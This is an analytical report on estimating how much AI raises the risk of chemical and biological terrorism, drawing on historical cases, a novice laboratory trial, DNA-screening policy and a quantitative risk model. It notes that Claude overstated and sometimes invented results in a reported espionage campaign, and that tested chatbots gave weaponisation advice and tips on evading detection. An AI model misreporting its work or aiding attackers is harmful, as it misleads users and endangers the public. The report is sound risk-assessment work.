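| Claude Code, the AI coding tool used in the espionage campaign | Preview in February 2025 | Detected in September 2025 | About 7 months |

Three hand-picked cases can't establish a trend, and the last involves a state-sponsored group rather than terrorists. But they make it hard to argue that dangerous people will take a decade to notice what AI can do.

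These cases are much less useful for estimating how much AI raises the success rate. Nobody ran the same campaigns without AI, so Anthropic's statement that they would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is a judgement. The company sees only what happens on its own systems, and these are again its most notable cases. Its analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 is a broader sample. It found that the most dangerous users differed from the rest in how well they organised the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill.

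### Why a virus is not software

A hacker needs a computer and an internet connection, whereas a CBRN attacker needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work. A hacker also loses little by failing, so he can try many targets. If he has a 10% chance against each one, his chance of getting into at least one of 30 is 96%. A plotter who spends a year and most of his savings on one biological attempt gets only one 10% chance. An AI system that is mediocre at both tasks could therefore produce many successful break-ins and hardly any successful weapons.

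AI errors are also easier to catch in a cyberattack than in making a toxin. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work. The operators had to check everything, but they could test a password in seconds. Aum tested its toxin on mice, and its own doctor was still unsure whether it worked.

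In one of Anthropic's cases, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired one. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. A biological novice would probably have a harder time, because the group already had expertise with the hardware and a rocket that misses at least gives its makers something to examine.

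Cyberattacks also provide little evidence about severity, because the harm in these cases was mostly stolen data and extortion. In February 2026, three months after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) still described an AI cyberattack that shuts down hospitals or blacks out cities as a future possibility.

### Hijackings before September 2001

Before September 2001, anyone could use many past cases to estimate how many people a hijacking might kill. Most hijackers wanted money, the release of prisoners or a flight to another country, so airlines told their crews to cooperate, and passengers usually survived. The deadliest hijacking until then ended in a runway collision in Guangzhou in 1990 that killed 128 people. The September 11 attacks on New York killed about 21 times as many. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that the vast majority of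 American deaths from terrorism occurred on that day.

The record of hijackings was accurate, but it described hijackers who took hostages. Once hijackers used the aircraft as weapons, the old death tolls no longer applied. CBRN forecasts could fail in the same way. Every recent biological attack has used a toxin, so the recent record would be a very poor guide to severity if attackers moved from toxins such as ricin to something contagious.

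A broader class of attacks would have given a better forecast. Clauset and Woodard used data on terrorism of all kinds to estimate a 30% chance of an attack as deadly as 9/11. Nobody could have predicted the use of aircraft from that estimate, but it did allow for a toll in the thousands, which would have seemed practically impossible based on the narrower class.

9/11 is weaker evidence about AI because no new technology made it possible. Passenger jets had been large enough for decades, but the hijackers had a new use for them. There had been some warning of this change. In December 1994, the hijackers of an Air France jet demanded far more fuel than they needed to reach Paris, and investigators came to suspect that they meant to crash the plane into the city. An analyst who studied unusual plots as well as average ones might have raised her estimate of the risk.

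### Choosing a comparison before knowing the answer

A sceptic can reply that such comparisons are too easy to find. Anyone who wants to frighten people can always find a weapon that spread or an attack that broke the pattern. We remember 9/11 because it was a surprise, and forget the many years when hijackings followed the usual pattern. People write books about dynamite and drones because terrorists adopted them.

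This objection is largely right. If we count only dynamite, assault rifles and drones, three out of three new weapons spread to violent groups. Adding nerve agents, radiological devices and engineered pathogens, all of which experts have at some time expected terrorists to adopt widely, lowers the rate to three out of six. But sceptics can make the same mistake by choosing only weapons that never spread. Dirty bombs are a reassuring comparison partly because we already know that the attacks Lugar's experts feared did not happen.

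To avoid this, a forecaster should write down her rule for including cases before looking at how they turned out. For the spread of weapons, the rule might be to include every technology that a government or a major study warned about within ten years of its appearance. That would include the false alarms as well as dynamite's successors. She should also say in advance which of the four quantities the comparison is for. Otherwise, if she uses the Black Death to estimate severity, its horror might also influence her estimate of how many people will attempt an attack.

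She should also decide in advance how to combine the classes. Suppose three classes give yearly risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their ordinary average is 3.7%, nearly all of it from the 10% class, while their geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1%. Either method is defensible, but someone who chooses after seeing both results can change the forecast almost fourfold without new evidence.

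Finally, a comparison should produce a prediction that could turn out wrong. Someone who thinks terrorists will take up AI for CBRN attacks as quickly as Islamic State took up drones, counting from the more capable AI systems of 2026, should expect serious AI-assisted attempts by about 2029. Some attempts may stay hidden for years, but if none has come to light by the mid-2030s, she should abandon the comparison instead of switching to a weapon that terrorists adopted more slowly.

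## Which of the old barriers does AI lower?

The history of dynamite and drones can help estimate how soon attackers will take up AI, but not what they will be able to do with it, which depends on what stopped earlier attackers. Analysts have blamed past failures on six barriers: missing information, lack of practical skill, trouble getting materials, poor delivery, bad organisation and the need to stay hidden. If AI lowers a barrier that was not stopping anyone, the success rate will hardly change. Researchers have tested AI's effect on the first two barriers fairly directly, but have little except expert judgement on the other four.

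AI most obviously helps with information. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times article, reports that biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies received detailed answers about turning pathogens into weapons. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". This could matter a good deal to a novice, who often doesn't know what to ask. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Even if the information was public, a chatbot that collects and organises it saves a plotter work, though that doesn't show it would help him in a laboratory.

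### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest test of that question, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They were paid by the hour to attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

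The team randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the latest chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the team blocked AI tools on their devices. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions and no human help.

Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, although the trial used a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues treated three of the tasks as the core steps: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Their main measure, registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three.

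| Measure | Chatbot group | Internet group | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Core sequence, estimated afterwards with a statistical model | – | – | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
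| Typical task, estimated afterwards with the same model | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The chatbot group did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference was one person. Its best result was in growing cells, where it also succeeded about six days earlier. The P values give the chance of seeing at least as large an advantage for the chatbot group if chatbots made no difference. The result for regular attenders passes the usual 5% test, but it is one of many comparisons and used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass.

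Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a single model. They estimated that chatbots multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an 85.5% probability that chatbots help at all. The intervals for this estimate and the main measure coincidentally have the same upper limit, 2.62, but come from different calculations.

Given these numbers, the chatbots of mid-2025 look very unlikely to produce a tenfold increase in the share of novices who complete the sequence. At the top of the interval for the main measure, about 17% of people would have finished instead of 6.6%. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

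However, the trial can't rule out that chatbots double the completion rate. The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with chatbots, a ratio of about 2.1, which is within the interval. The team calculated that a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of a participant's odds of finishing. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that chatbots had no effect.

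In the same model, AI makes a novice only 1.32 times as likely to complete the whole sequence of three tasks. Multiplying the estimate for a typical task, 1.42, across all three would give a nearly threefold increase. The effect on the sequence is smaller perhaps because the people who can complete all three tasks are able enough to need less help. Walsh's illustrative calculation, in which small gains at five steps compounded into a threefold increase in risk, may overstate the effect of AI for the same reason.

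The chatbot group did make more progress before it failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Someone who kept working for more than eight weeks might turn that lead into a finished product.

The trial was easier than a real plot in some ways, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, find suppliers or combine the separate tasks into one project, and the team simplified some of the DNA work. But participants also could not study the subject at home or ask anyone for advice, which made the work harder. The 6.6% therefore does not estimate an attack's success rate. A forecaster can use the ratio between the groups, but only for the laboratory part of the work and only for AI systems of that generation.

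### Wrong advice or lack of skill?

People who believe in the tacit-knowledge barrier could reasonably see the trial as support, because the chatbots had plenty of information and their users still failed. A later analysis by researchers at SecureBio and RAND complicates this interpretation.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the chatbot group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill: working out which pieces of DNA to join and how. In the original analysis, 60 people requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to assemble the DNA correctly, so it looked as if most people had the right plan but failed at the lab work.

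But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used wrong pieces in their final attempt, and another 4 used the right pieces with the wrong method. So only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

| | By the original count | By the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| People with a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| People who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

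On the new count, 60 people requested materials and 12 succeeded. Of the other 48, 31 had the wrong plan and 17 failed with the right one. If all 60 had started with the right plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who had it (41%), about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that those with wrong plans might have failed later anyway.

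The analysis shows that bad advice was a real obstacle. A lack of tacit knowledge may also have been one, since most people with a workable plan still failed. Bad advice is already becoming less of an obstacle, as Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, which helps novices because they tend to ask them.

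Growing cells was also easier to learn than one would expect if tacit knowledge were a strong barrier. It requires clean technique and an eye for whether cells look healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Some skills that a written protocol can't convey may be easy enough to learn from a video.

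An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs defends the barrier on other grounds. It argues that people must adapt any written protocol to the place where they use it, because the water, equipment, ingredients and local expertise differ, and that step-by-step AI instructions do not remove this problem. The trial could not test this properly because everyone worked in the same well-equipped laboratory, and a plotter in a rented house would have more to adapt.

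Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The cost is modest for the AI industry, but developers release new models much faster than researchers can run such trials. Forecasters will therefore usually have laboratory evidence only about models at least a generation old.

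### What a high test score means

In the meantime, people rely on written tests. The best known in this field is the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026), a press release for an Australian campaign, reports that one AI model outperformed 94% of experts at this kind of troubleshooting. The campaign's open letter concludes that the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon from synthetic DNA used to be rare and that this "has changed".

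That conclusion goes too far. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices who used chatbots chosen partly for their high scores on this test completed the core sequence no more often than novices without them.

One likely reason is that experts wrote the test questions, in technical language and with the relevant details included. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, guess which details matter and describe them to the chatbot. Participants in the trial could upload pictures of their experiments, but 40% of the chatbot group never did. A novice may also miss an error in the chatbot's answer that an expert might catch, and build the next two weeks of work on it. Participants who exchanged more text with the chatbots were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

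Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who used chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

A high score is better evidence about trained users than about beginners, because trained users can ask precise questions and check the answers. A forecaster should therefore raise her estimate more for someone like Endo, who knew viruses but had to work with bacteria, than for a complete beginner. But she can't tell from the novice trial how much more, and a trained user may also need less help to begin with.

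### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" in biology since July 2025. It applied the rating and stricter safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out that the models would seriously help novices, not because it had shown that they did. The trial in which chatbots helped less than expected was under way that same month, so a precautionary rating is compatible with a small measured effect.

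In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 reaches its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not the one for novel weapons. The threshold for known weapons is the relevant one for comparisons with the past, because Aum and al-Qaeda sought agents that states had already studied, and no group in the record got far with anything new. A model that passes only this threshold could help someone repeat an old project with fewer mistakes, while one that also passed the threshold for novel weapons could support attacks with no precedent in databases of past attacks.

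Both ratings are companies' judgements of what their own models could do, and neither provides a figure that a forecaster could multiply by a base rate. Still, Anthropic's finding concerns a model released more than a year after the trial, so anyone who cites the trial as proof that AI gives little help is relying on evidence from weaker systems than an attacker might use now.

Novel weapons are also where specialised systems, as opposed to chatbots, matter. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study, published in August 2026, in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect only bacteria and might lead to new treatments. The researchers were experts in a leading laboratory, so the study is better evidence of what is becoming possible than of who can do it.

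### Materials, and the new rules on DNA orders

Advice from a chatbot can't replace a missing ingredient. Lacking one was a serious obstacle for Aum, which never seems to have had a dangerous organism.

Companies now sell DNA made to order, which gives attackers a route they did not have in 1990. The danger became clear in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace how private companies then developed software for voluntary use in checking orders for dangerous sequences.

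On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which will come fully into force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that a government institute has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also requires machines that make DNA inside a laboratory to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

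These penalties are real, but they fall on recipients of federal research grants, who are unlikely to include a cult or a lone attacker. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that the policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. It could still affect them indirectly, because a supplier that must screen orders for universities may find it simplest to screen all orders. Some of the largest suppliers already do so voluntarily. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the American market might push foreign suppliers to screen orders too.

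*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("New US Rules on Synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026) reports what several specialists told Science magazine about the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether the institute responsible would get the money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, though he found some key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it applies only within the United States and does not cover DNA machines already in use. She considers screening necessary but only one of many measures, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

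The earlier rules had also run into practical trouble. They were due to change on 13 October to require suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared. AI makes this screening harder. In computer tests published in October 2025, screening software missed some AI-redesigned proteins. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies had released fixes before the study was published.

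AI companies evidently regard materials as an important barrier. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter calling for mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. This fits the view that advice alone is not enough to make a weapon, though a rule for DNA suppliers would also place little burden on AI companies.

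Forecasters should include such defences when they estimate the effect of AI. Suppose AI multiplies a novice's chance of succeeding in the laboratory by 1.4, the trial's central estimate for a typical task, while screening halves his chance of getting what he needs. His overall chance of success falls by 30%, but it would rise by 40% if screening did not affect him. Screening does not hinder a chemical attack, so forecasters would need a separate estimate for sarin.

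### Delivery, organisation and staying hidden

Nobody has measured whether AI helps an attacker deliver a weapon, and for good reason nobody is likely to run a realistic trial, so the evidence is limited to what chatbots write. One chatbot that Relman tested identified a weakness in a large transit system while describing a hypothetical release. This is alarming, but Aum had no trouble choosing targets. Its biological attacks failed because its equipment broke down and its material was harmless. Delivery also matters less for an agent that spreads from person to person, so any AI help with it would matter most for chemicals, toxins and bacteria such as anthrax.

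AI could in principle help with organisation by letting one person do the work of several. The trial provides a little evidence on this, because its participants worked alone. Only about one in twenty of those with chatbots completed the core sequence, though automation might change that. In early 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients. They cut the cost of making a standard protein by about 40%, but people still had to keep the laboratory running. An attacker would also need access to such a laboratory, and its owners could see what he was doing.

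AI could make a plot easier or harder to keep secret. A chatbot can spare a plotter the risk of recruiting an expert, and SFist notes that some chatbots suggested ways to avoid detection. But the AI company may notice his questions, and under the new policy a suspicious DNA order can be reported directly to the FBI. Border checks are a weaker defence. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* argues that American interceptions of biological material have depended more on luck than on design, and that border agents lack standard procedures for identifying what they seize.

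Investigators have become better at tracing attacks since the anthrax letters, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense thinks the United States is not fully ready to identify who is responsible for the next one, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. The commission adds that AI could design agents that evade existing attribution methods, and could also improve those methods.

### Which past failures would AI have prevented?

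The table lists the failures whose causes are reasonably clear from the historical record, with a judgement of what a capable, uncensored AI adviser would have changed in each case. Preventing one failure would not have guaranteed a successful attack.

| Past failure | Main obstacle | Would AI plausibly have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aum's sarin plant never reached factory production | Engineers it tried and failed to recruit | Yes |
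| Islamic State's mustard agent was weak | Probably technical skill | Yes |
| Aum's botulinum toxin harmed nobody | Several possible technical errors, and a leadership that ignored poor test results | In part |
| Aum's anthrax came from a harmless vaccine strain | No dangerous strain, and fear of being traced | Probably not |
| Aum's sprayer kept breaking down | Haste, since the cult knew of a better machine | Probably not |
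| Al-Qaeda's anthrax project produced no weapon | A specialist unwilling to do laboratory work, and too little money, staff and time | Probably not |
| The ricin plot in Gujarat ended before any attack | Arrest | No |

Aum's sarin plant is the most worrying case. The cult already had a method that worked on a small scale, and an AI system could have replaced the engineers it lacked. If Nakagawa was right that factory production was only a few years away, the AI would only have needed to save the cult time. Islamic State was in a similar position, with territory, labour and a product that worked poorly. The Yemeni group that used Claude in place of rocket engineers is a reason for caution, because its test appears to have failed anyway.

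Advice would have made less difference to the biological failures. An AI system might have told Endo that his plan to make a vaccine strain lethal was hopeless, and it could have suggested better ways to test the toxin, but Aum's leaders had already ignored the test results they had.

The laboratory trial gave biological tasks to novices working alone. Aum and Islamic State, the attackers AI would most plausibly have helped, had staff, money and partly successful chemical programmes. The trial's modest result is therefore no reason to be confident that AI would give groups like those only modest help.

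## How have analysts turned the record into numbers for AI-assisted attacks?

Trials and written tests measure how much AI helps a person with a particular task. A company deciding whether to release a model also wants to know how much more likely the model would make a mass-casualty attack. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, has published perhaps the most detailed attempt to estimate that increase from trial and test results.

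He models a single threat, a lone actor who makes a virus and starts an epidemic with it. A lone actor can be up to five people, provided no terrorist organisation or state directs them, and an epidemic has to kill more than 10,000 people within three years. These definitions exclude nearly everything in the record. Aum had more than five people working on its weapons. The anthrax letters may have come from one man, but they killed five people with a disease that does not spread from person to person. Since no past attack fits both definitions, there is no base rate to look up, and he builds one from six factors:

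expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × radicalisation × escalation × deaths per epidemic

The table gives his central values for the present, before AI reaches the abilities he worries about. Where there are three values, they are for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else.

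| Factor | Meaning | Central value | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Those with the money to try | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Education and wealth statistics |
| Laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | Judgement, including a survey |
| Operational success | Share of those who would also get the materials, stay hidden and release the virus | 67%; 33%; 33% | Past attacks and other crimes, adjusted by judgement |
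| Radicalisation | Share who would try in a given year, putting in at least a month | 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 per million | Past attacks, other violence and judgement |
| Escalation | Share of releases that become epidemics | 20% | Judgement |
| Deaths | Average toll of an epidemic | 2.5 million | Natural epidemics |

The number of people is the easiest to check. For biologists with doctorates, Righetti multiplies the roughly 2,600 Americans who qualify each year by 16 years, assumes 60% could afford the equipment, and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. That gives about 87,000, which he rounds to 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources.

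Laboratory success is much shakier. He found only one published numerical estimate, from 12 experts who gave novices a chance of 0% to 5% and highly skilled people 55% to 75%. A larger survey implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for people with doctorates. The trial by Hong and colleagues has since tested this factor, and its results cut both ways: 6.6% of novices without chatbots completed the core steps, well above his 1%, but chatbots added nothing measurable. (His 1% also allows for people who give up early, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

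Past attacks matter more for estimating operational success. In START's data, terrorists who tried to obtain a CBRN weapon succeeded in 45% of 581 attempts, but individuals who wanted a biological agent succeeded in only 10 of 48, or 21%. Righetti also cites Carus for 8 successes among 14 interested terrorist groups, or 57%, although the rate would be 30% if measured against all 27 terrorist cases that Carus confirmed. Outside terrorism, he notes that 2 of 32 plots to assassinate American presidents injured the target and 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. These rates range from 6% to 78%, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. He estimates that novices in general would succeed about 20% of the time, then raises the figure because anyone who had already succeeded in the laboratory would be unusually capable.

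He estimates the rate of radicalisation among science graduates from two comparisons. Rose Hadshar, a researcher who compiled a database of past cases for him, found about two science graduates who might have used a contagious agent if they could have. He treats this as two attempts in 200 million person-years, or 0.01 per million. Publicly listed plots against American presidents are about ten times as common. His estimate of 0.03 is roughly midway between the two in orders of magnitude. For people with doctorates, the survey suggested 1 to 100 per million, but he considers some of those answers unreasonably high and uses 0.3.

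Hidden plots are a serious problem for this factor. Public sources list about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years, yet some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it. His laboratory and operational rates come from different lists of plots, so counting hidden failures would raise the number of plots without lowering those rates to compensate. If the true number of would-be epidemic terrorists were 30 times the recorded number, his final figure could be 30 times too low.

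For escalation, he multiplies a 40% chance that some known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a virus, and an 80% chance that it then takes hold. The product is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. He relies heavily on private conversations with experts and withholds some details as sensitive, so outsiders can't check this factor properly. The surveyed experts split into two camps over whether any suitable virus is known.

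### How long would an attacker keep trying?

Righetti's rule of thumb that half of the remaining plotters drop out each time the effort doubles is an input to laboratory success, one of the six factors. For the case studies behind the rule, Hadshar used public accounts to estimate how many months each bomb plot, biological plot or biological crime had taken. In the data on lone terrorists' preparations, mostly for shootings and bombings, about half had done something like firearms training, and about a quarter something as demanding as raising money.

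| Effort | Hadshar's case studies | Survey | Righetti's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months or more | 46–58% | about 35% | 32% |
| 6 months or more | 37–64% | about 15% | 16% |
| 12 months or more | 5–45% | about 5% | 8% |
| 24 months or more | 5–25% | about 1% | 4% |

His figures, which count only people who have already worked for a month, are closer to the survey than to the case studies. That seems reasonable. The case studies probably overstate how long people persist, because a plot that collapses after five weeks seldom leaves enough evidence to write about.

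The choice can be followed through to the 1% for science graduates. The median survey respondent gave such a person a 0.8% chance of making the virus after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. On Righetti's figures, 16% of plotters stop between three and six months, 8% stop between six and twelve, and 8% go on for at least a year:

(16% × 0.8%) + (8% × 3.5%) + (8% × 7%) = 0.97%

Using the midpoints of the case-study ranges instead gives an answer of about 2.7%. Nearly tripling this group's laboratory success would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic only from 0.17% to 0.24%, because most of the present risk in the model comes from people with doctorates.

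### The sum, group by group

Righetti's main AI scenario assumes two worrying test results. In the first, a trial finds that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. In the second, a panel from the security community gives attack plans written with AI's help an average score of 7 out of 9. In an earlier RAND study, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5.

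For people with doctorates, the calculation without AI runs as follows. Of 150,000 people, 20% could make the virus and 67% of those could also carry out the rest of the plan, which leaves 20,100. At 0.3 per million, they would release a virus 0.006 times a year, and a fifth of the releases would become epidemics, so the yearly chance is about 0.12%. The same steps for the other groups give:

| Group | People able, without AI | Yearly chance of an epidemic, without AI | People able, with AI | Yearly chance of an epidemic, with AI |
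|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 20,100 | 0.12% | 40,200 | 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 66,000 | 0.04% | 726,000 | 0.87% |
| Everyone else | 66,000 | 0.01% | 660,000 | 0.26% |
| Total | 152,100 | 0.17% | 1,426,200 | 1.38% |

People with doctorates account for 70% of the risk in the first case and 18% in the second. Most of the risk in the AI scenario therefore comes from people who could not have made the virus before, and there is no historical record of what such people do once they can.

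The published results are slightly lower, at 0.15% and about 1.0%. Righetti gives each factor a range rather than multiplying only the central values. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer draws a value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this 100,000 times. His headline figures are the medians of those runs.

The operational factor in his calculation is a success rate, but his summary table labels it as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". Taken literally, the label would mean that the police catch trained biologists twice as often as novices. He argues instead that biologists succeed more often because they have a believable reason for the work, and he multiplies by the figures as success rates, going from 33,000 biologists who could make a virus to 22,000 who could carry out the plan. Someone who took the label literally and used the remaining 33% and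 67% would get 2.4% with AI instead of 1.4%. They would still get 0.17% without AI, so the mistake would be easy to miss.

The rate for people without doctorates also varies within the report, from 26% in the later tables to 33% in the summary table and 50% in the text. The yearly chance in the AI scenario is 1.1% with the 26% rate and 2.0% with the 50% rate.

### How much of the increase comes from the test result?

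The laboratory test in Righetti's scenario covers only science graduates, but he changes several other numbers too. He assumes that an AI system this helpful would double the laboratory success of people with doctorates and raise everyone else's tenfold. He also doubles the radicalisation rate for people without doctorates. The table adds these changes one at a time.

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
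|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| Everyone else's rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| That of people with doctorates rises from 20% to 40% | 0.81% |
| Radicalisation doubles for people without doctorates | 1.38% |

Without the doubled radicalisation rate, the risk rises to 0.81%, less than five times the starting figure instead of eight times. The doubling accounts for almost half of the increase, and the result that the trial would measure accounts for only a third. These shares depend on the order of the steps, because the factors multiply, but in any order a large part of the increase comes from a guess about how people would react to better odds.

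It may be a good guess, since plotters seem to adjust their plans to what they can do. But a company that said a laboratory trial implied the 1.0% figure would be claiming more than the trial could show.

Righetti leaves the operational factor unchanged, even though better planning is half of what defines the scenario. He assumes that AI's help with planning would roughly offset the lower average ability of the people newly able to make a virus. In a more ambitious scenario, AI also helps to find a dangerous new virus. For that scenario, he raises the average toll of an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million, and expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, although the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%.

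### How wide are the ranges?

Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to about 13% with it. The upper end of each range is at least 70 times the lower end. The lower end of the range with AI equals the median without it.

Ranges this wide also affect the death tolls. He reports 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, and values the difference at about $100 billion. The two death tolls are medians, but an expected number of deaths should be an average, and a few enormous epidemics pull the average far above the median. Multiplying his central values gives about 4,300 and 34,400 deaths. If the simulated totals are roughly log-normal, ranges as wide as his imply averages of about 8,000 and 58,000, and the increase would cost over $400 billion. On his own assumptions, his totals are therefore low for a reader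 who worries mainly about the worst outcomes.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates for each factor. Righetti deliberately chose experts whose published views differed. The group's median was 0.1% a year without AI (range 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (range 0.1% to 3.3%). The six experts alone went from 0.2% to 0.6%, a threefold increase compared with Righetti's sevenfold one. They thought 350,000 people would be able to carry out an attack in the AI scenario, instead of 981,000.

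This is broad agreement, but the reviewers had read a draft with his figures and reasoning before they answered, so it is weak evidence of what they would have written without seeing it. The remaining disagreements are more informative. For some factors, two reviewers gave 90% ranges that did not overlap, so each thought the other's view very unlikely.

### A survey of 68 forecasters

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Bridget Williams and colleagues surveyed a larger group: 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. Participants were not shown anyone else's estimates. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how that chance would change if AI reached various abilities by early 2026.

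The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants did not expect AI to match that team until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. Most forecasters were therefore off by more than five years on the one part of the problem that anyone could check quickly. This means they based their 0.3% on AI being much weaker in 2028 than it already was in 2025, though it doesn't show that they were wrong about attackers.

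Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that their estimate for 2028 should now be 1.5%. But some may have assumed that an AI system with such a score would also be very useful to novices, and the trial by Hong and colleagues gives reason to doubt that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the trial's results. Superforecasters had predicted those results better than the biosecurity and virology experts. The forecasters also said the risk would be twice as high if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

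The original answers do not fit together very well. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, and at 1.5% if AI got a high score on a written test, though enabling millions of people to make a virus is surely more dangerous. The gap is small, and medians of separate questions can behave oddly, but it suggests that many participants were reacting to AI becoming dangerous in general more than to the particular ability described. Righetti's model gives a risk of about 4% a year from science graduates alone if half of them could make the virus.

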